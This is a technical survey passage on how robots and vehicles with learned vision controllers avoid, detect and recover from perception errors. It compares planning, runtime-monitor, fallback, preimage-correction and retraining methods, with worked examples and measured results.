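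In *PAMPC*, Falanga, Foehn and colleagues (2018) built perception into the flight controller of a small quadrotor drone. They used model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first command and plans again. The controller updated its two-second plan a hundred times a second. It penalised plans for leaving the route and for control effort, as is usual, but also for letting a landmark sit far from the centre of the image and for letting it move quickly across the image, which causes blur.

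These goals conflict because a quadrotor has to tilt to accelerate, and tilting turns the camera. When Falanga and colleagues told the drone to fly between two points at the same height, it climbed on the way, because extra upward thrust reduces the tilt it needs. Accelerating forwards at 5 m/s² takes a tilt of 27° in level flight, but only 21° if the drone also accelerates upwards at 3 m/s². In a dark room with two lit spots, the drone turned to keep a lit spot in view, since its position estimate would otherwise have drifted quickly.

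This controller only penalizes poor visibility, so it can accept some loss of visibility to go faster. A visible feature can also be the wrong one. The side marking that sent the taxiing aircraft off the runway was plainly visible, and a controller that rewards visibility could have kept it in view.

### Planning with a map of the error

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans with measured errors instead. A pre-trained image network and a small learned layer reduce each picture to a few numbers, which should depend linearly on the state. A program then uses recorded pictures to fit a smooth function b(x) that lies above nearly all the errors. Unlike the small-gain condition, which uses a single slope, b(x) can be larger in some states than in others.

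The program chooses the planned path and the feedback gains together. At each step, every safety limit has to satisfy

planned value + Σ |effect of the error at step j| × b(planned state at j) + allowance for disturbances ≤ limit

Suppose a 1 m measurement error at any one of ten steps can move the vehicle's final position by 0.5 m. If the error bound b is 0.4 m along the route, the vehicle could end up to 2 m from its target. On a detour where b is 0.05 m, it ends within 0.25 m. A certainty-equivalent design chooses the path as if every measurement were perfect and adds the margins afterwards, so the smaller errors on the detour don't affect its choice of path.

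In the light-dark test, a point moving across a plane has to finish inside a target area. Position errors are small in a lit area and larger elsewhere, and VISION-SLS sends the point to the light first. The table shows the share of 750 runs (50 from each of 15 starts) that reached the target safely. The second test is a simulated car park with an overhead camera and a nearly opaque patch over the middle.

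| Controller | Light-dark | Car park |
|---|---|---|
| VISION-SLS | 100% | 98.53% |
| Certainty-equivalent | 90.13% | 93.47% |
| Seeks information, no safety margins | 87.73% | 48.13% |

The controller that sought better measurements without keeping margins did worst in both tests, so better measurements alone were not enough. In a third test, where a simulated humanoid performed a backflip, the error bound was the same everywhere. No route offered better measurements, so the certainty-equivalent design gave the same solution as VISION-SLS.

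VISION-SLS guarantees that no run breaks a limit as long as b(x) bounds the error, but 1.6% of the car park runs broke one. The fitted bound covered 99% of test states. If the error at each step independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, about 26% of 30-step runs would contain at least one such error. The guarantee would not cover those runs, although most of them would still end safely.

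A separate comparison used a one-tenth-scale racing car with 64 laser measurements instead of images. VISION-SLS was safe in 100% of runs, compared with the 93% that Shuo Yang and colleagues reported in 2023 for a controller based on conformal prediction. Leeman and colleagues credit the result to choosing the path and feedback together. But they took the 93% from published results without running a side-by-side test, and the two methods also bound the error differently, so the comparison does not isolate the value of avoiding poor perception.

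On the runway with the stripe, b would be about 6 m at positions 5 to 7 m from the centreline. A vehicle at 8 m could stay there until the stripe ended and then cross to the centreline. If no calibration pictures were taken in the 5 to 7 m band, b would be close to zero there, and the plan would take the vehicle into the band, where it would get stuck.

### When a better view is dangerous

A robot exploring an unfamiliar place often gets the most useful views near unexplored areas, where it is also most likely to hit something. Khass, Cosse and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields*, studied this conflict with control barrier functions. Such a function, h, is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger, and the controller may only choose commands that satisfy

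rate of change of h ≥ −γ α(h)

where γ is a positive constant and α(h) shrinks to zero with h. The closer the robot is to danger, the more slowly it may approach. Khass and colleagues use one barrier function for collision risk and others for viewing, one of which keeps the camera pointing roughly in the direction that would add most to the robot's map.

Suppose the safety rule limits speed to 0.3 m/s and the viewing rule requires at least 0.5 m/s. If both constraints are strict, no command satisfies them and the program returns nothing. Khass and colleagues keep the safety rule strict but allow a shortfall δ in the viewing rule, with a penalty of wδ or wδ². Here the robot drives at 0.3 m/s and δ is 0.2. In their simulations, the robot gave up the better view in narrow or cluttered places and returned to it in open space. The squared penalty left slightly larger safety margins than the linear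 one.

If the weight w is too high, the problem returns. The robot heads more strongly for uncertain regions, and once it is near an obstacle, its limited speed and turning rate may leave no command that restores safety. Even without a viewing goal, strict safety constraints did not keep every run safe. In each scene, 98% to 100% of 100 simulated runs were safe.

Putting safety first also means that the robot gives up good views when it is near obstacles. The office robot described earlier chose many of its worst waypoints near obstacles, so a robot with similar perception would get the least help seeing well in the places where it most needs that help.

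### Why a monitor can miss a trap

Planning cannot help a vehicle that is already in a poorly perceived state and has no sign of it. Every estimate is zero both at the painted stripe and on the centreline, so a monitor needs information beyond estimates and commands to tell the two apart.

One check compares each estimate with the prediction of a motion model, which uses the previous estimate and command. At a gain of 0.1, a vehicle arriving from 10 m moves from 7.29 m to 6.56 m, but its estimate drops from 7.29 m to 0.56 m. The model predicted 6.56 m, so the 6 m discrepancy is obvious. At the next step, the estimate falls by 6 cm, as commanded, and every later estimate also agrees with the model. The check can therefore detect the error only when the vehicle enters the band, and can't detect it if the vehicle starts inside.

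A deliberate probing movement can also expose a wrong estimate. If the network outputs "centred" everywhere on a dark stretch of road, steering 50 cm to the left reveals the fault because the estimate stays at zero. But at the stripe, the same movement changes the estimate by 50 cm, just as it would on the centreline. Only a movement of more than 1 m takes the vehicle out of the band and makes the estimate jump. The engineer has to guess how far the vehicle should move, and even a correctly centred vehicle has to make these movements.

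A second sensor avoids this guesswork. Suppose a satellite receiver has a typical error of 2 m, and the monitor raises an alarm when the receiver and camera differ by more than 3 m. With one reading, the monitor misses the trap 7% of the time and gives a false alarm on the centreline 13% of the time. Averaging four independent readings reduces these rates to about 0.1% and 0.3%. But averaging does not help if a nearby building reflects the satellite signal and shifts all four readings the same way.

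Disagreement among copies of a network is an unreliable sign that the system is unsafe. In *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) trained five versions of the taxiing network from different starting weights and marked an image as anomalous when the five estimates disagreed. This method missed states where the networks agreed on a wrong answer and raised false alarms in states where they disagreed but the aircraft was safe.

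### Learning which pictures lead to failure

The picture can contain evidence that the estimate leaves out, since the runway looks different from the stripe than from the centreline. Gupta and colleagues used this difference to train a detector. They computed backward reachable tubes for the taxiing aircraft on three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. They then rendered 20,000 pictures for each of the 12 combinations. They labelled a picture anomalous if the aircraft would leave the runway within eight seconds from that state, regardless of the size of the perception error.

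Tests took place at 5 p.m., a time absent from the training data, at the same three airports and two new ones. The detector caught 90% to 97% of the anomalous pictures and classified 90% to 98% of all pictures correctly. It flagged runway markings that confuse the network, though no one had labelled them. It also flagged a view near the runway's edge by day but accepted the same view at night, when the runway lights help the network.

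The fallback slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for each picture flagged as anomalous. In one test case, this reduced the share of states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.75% to 18.24%, so about seven tenths of the failures remained. Gentle braking may explain some of the remaining failures. At 25 pictures per second, an aircraft travelling at 5 m/s would need 20 seconds and 50 m to stop, even if every picture were flagged. The detector also made most of its mistakes near the boundary of the tube, where almost identical pictures can have different outcomes, and it missed failures caused by yellow lines, which no training runway had.

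The trap at the stripe lies outside the tube, so pictures from there would be labelled "safe" and this detector would miss the trap. Engineers could also label as unsafe any start from which the vehicle is still far from the centreline after, say, a minute. They would also have to recompute the labels whenever they changed the network or steering law.

### Fallbacks that don't need the camera

Once a monitor raises an alarm, the vehicle needs a safe fallback. A delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails might come down on a busy road. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) ensure in advance that a safe fallback exists. They assume that some measurements stay accurate when vision fails, such as an aircraft's speed or a drone's tilt and velocity. A recovery set is a group of states in which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely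 using only those measurements. For the drone, it could be all states in which the drone has landed away from the road.

At every step, the controller makes a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set without vision. Both start with the same command, so the vehicle can switch to the fallback at the next step. Suppose an aircraft drifting sideways at 0.5 m/s brakes evenly to a stop in 6 seconds, covering 1.5 m. If its position estimate can be wrong by up to 1.3 m, the controller must keep the estimated position at least 2.8 m from the edge, even while vision is working.

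The monitor uses the error that a second network makes when it compresses and redraws each picture, which tends to be large for unfamiliar pictures. To set the alarm threshold, Sinha and colleagues record this score at the first perception fault in each calibration run. Because each run supplies one score, repeated checks along a run do not break the argument. The chance of missing a fault is at most

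δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV

where δ is the chosen risk, n is the number of calibration runs with a fault, and TV is the total variation distance between first-fault data in calibration and in operation. To remove the last term, they collect the calibration runs with the same controller and a simulated perfect monitor, and keep the mix of environments the same.

The monitor was calibrated on 100 simulated taxiing runs and tested on 900 in changing weather. With a total risk of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would have left the runway without the fallback.

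The bound holds even if the score is unrelated to perception errors, but the controller may then be useless, because a threshold that catches 90% of faults would also flag about 90% of good pictures. A familiar-looking stripe could cause this problem, since the second network would redraw it well. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so each false alarm ends the trip.

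### Acting on the riskiest explanation

A vehicle can sometimes keep going if its controller allows for every state that could have produced an estimate. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a perception contract in reverse to find this set of states, called the preimage. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set were the true one. For example, if the estimated distance to the car ahead is 30 m in fog but the true distance could be anywhere from 18 to 34 m, the controller brakes for 18 m.

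Miao and colleagues learned the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs. They then simulated 54 driving scenarios, which combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering laws. All were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe. In the 12 that still failed, the true state was outside the learned preimage at some point. On separate test data, the preimage contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

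| Steering law | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The perception networks and the correction were the same in every row, so the steering law strongly affected whether the correction worked. Some steering laws may tolerate errors better than others. Some may also take the car to states where the learned preimage is less accurate, because the training data came from runs of a controller that stayed safe.

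This method can free the vehicle at the stripe. An estimate of zero could mean 0 or 6 m, so the controller steers as if the vehicle were at 6 m. At a gain of 0.1, the vehicle moves to 5.4 m and then 4.86 m, which takes it out of the band. However, it never settles on the centreline, because the estimate is equally ambiguous there. It ends up moving back and forth between about 1 and 1.5 m to the left.

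If there were a second misread stripe 6 m to the left, an estimate of zero could also mean −6 m, and the two risky positions would need opposite commands. The proof by Miao and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that any command that is safe in the riskiest state also be safe in the less risky ones. The preimage must also include the trap. If the training data contain no pictures from the band, the controller takes an estimate of zero to mean only "centred", and the vehicle stays where it is.

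### Retraining, then driving again

Engineers can also repair the network itself by retraining it on pictures from failing states, much as DAgger does in imitation learning. But the vehicle then reaches states that those pictures don't cover. If an aircraft leaves the runway at 110 m, its failure data contain no pictures from 190 m. After retraining fixes the first fault, the aircraft may reach 190 m and fail because of a second one.

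Chakraborty and colleagues found that retraining removed some failures but created others. Experiments with several rounds of retraining give some idea of how quickly the gains shrink.

*iTeach* (2024) retrained a network that separates objects in a robot's camera images. In each round, a person chose a scene that the current network handled badly, which took about 20 seconds. The network's score rose from 26.1 to 62.8 after one round and to 76.6 after five. It reached 80.3 with 20 scenes and only 80.7 with 30. In a longer training run on all the collected data, scores on three older test sets also rose slightly. However, these scores measure perception on test images, and the person, rather than the network's own errors, determined what the camera recorded next.

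*F4R* (2026) sends a robot back to work after each round of training and uses its new failures to guide the next round. Performance improved gradually over three rounds on two tasks. In a separate test of picking up fruit under changes in layout, lighting, background and clutter, average success rose from 46.25% to 90%. Clutter remained the hardest condition, with success rising from 25% to 70%.

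*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) automates the choice of training data for driving models, such as scenes where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. The first round uses equal amounts of data for each combination of conditions and difficulty. The failure rate in each combination then determines the mix for the next round. This focuses training on known weaknesses, but a new failure that fits none of the combinations would not affect the rates.

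Retraining can raise the success rate while introducing new faults. If it removes ten starting states that lead to failure and creates four others, the total falls by six. Engineers would have to compare the failing states before and after each round to notice the four new ones.

### What the remedies cost

The measured costs are in different units, and each method depends on different prior knowledge.

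| Method | Measured cost | What engineers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Falanga and colleagues | 3.53 ms per control update | Landmarks that are safe to rely on |
| Leeman and colleagues | 3.6 s to plan a 4.5 s drive in the car park | The size of the error in each state |
| Gupta and colleagues | Processing rate falls from 33 to 25 pictures per second | Pictures from failing states |
| Sinha and colleagues | Under 20% of stops were unnecessary | Reliable backup measurements and safe places to stop |
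| Miao and colleagues | 2.8% more time per drive | The states that could produce each estimate |
| *iTeach* | About 20 s of human effort per scene | Scenes where the network fails |

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in ordinary use than in Sinha and colleagues' test, which included rain and snow that often made vision fail. If a real fault occurs on one drive in 1,000 and the monitor gives a false alarm on 1% of the others, it would stop about ten vehicles unnecessarily for each real fault. Slowing down, as Gupta and colleagues' aircraft does, makes a false alarm less disruptive but gives less protection when the alarm is real.

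Planning around poorly perceived states lengthens the route instead, and the benefit depends on an accurate error map. If an airport repaints its markings, the old map becomes unreliable. Leeman and colleagues can refit the error bound b(x) without retraining the perception network, and in the car park 50 calibration pictures gave a bound that covered 91.4% of test states. But the states that the bound doesn't cover may be the ones that matter. If a new marking misleads the network in a band only 20 cm wide on a 20 m runway, 50 randomly placed pictures have about a 60% chance of missing the band.
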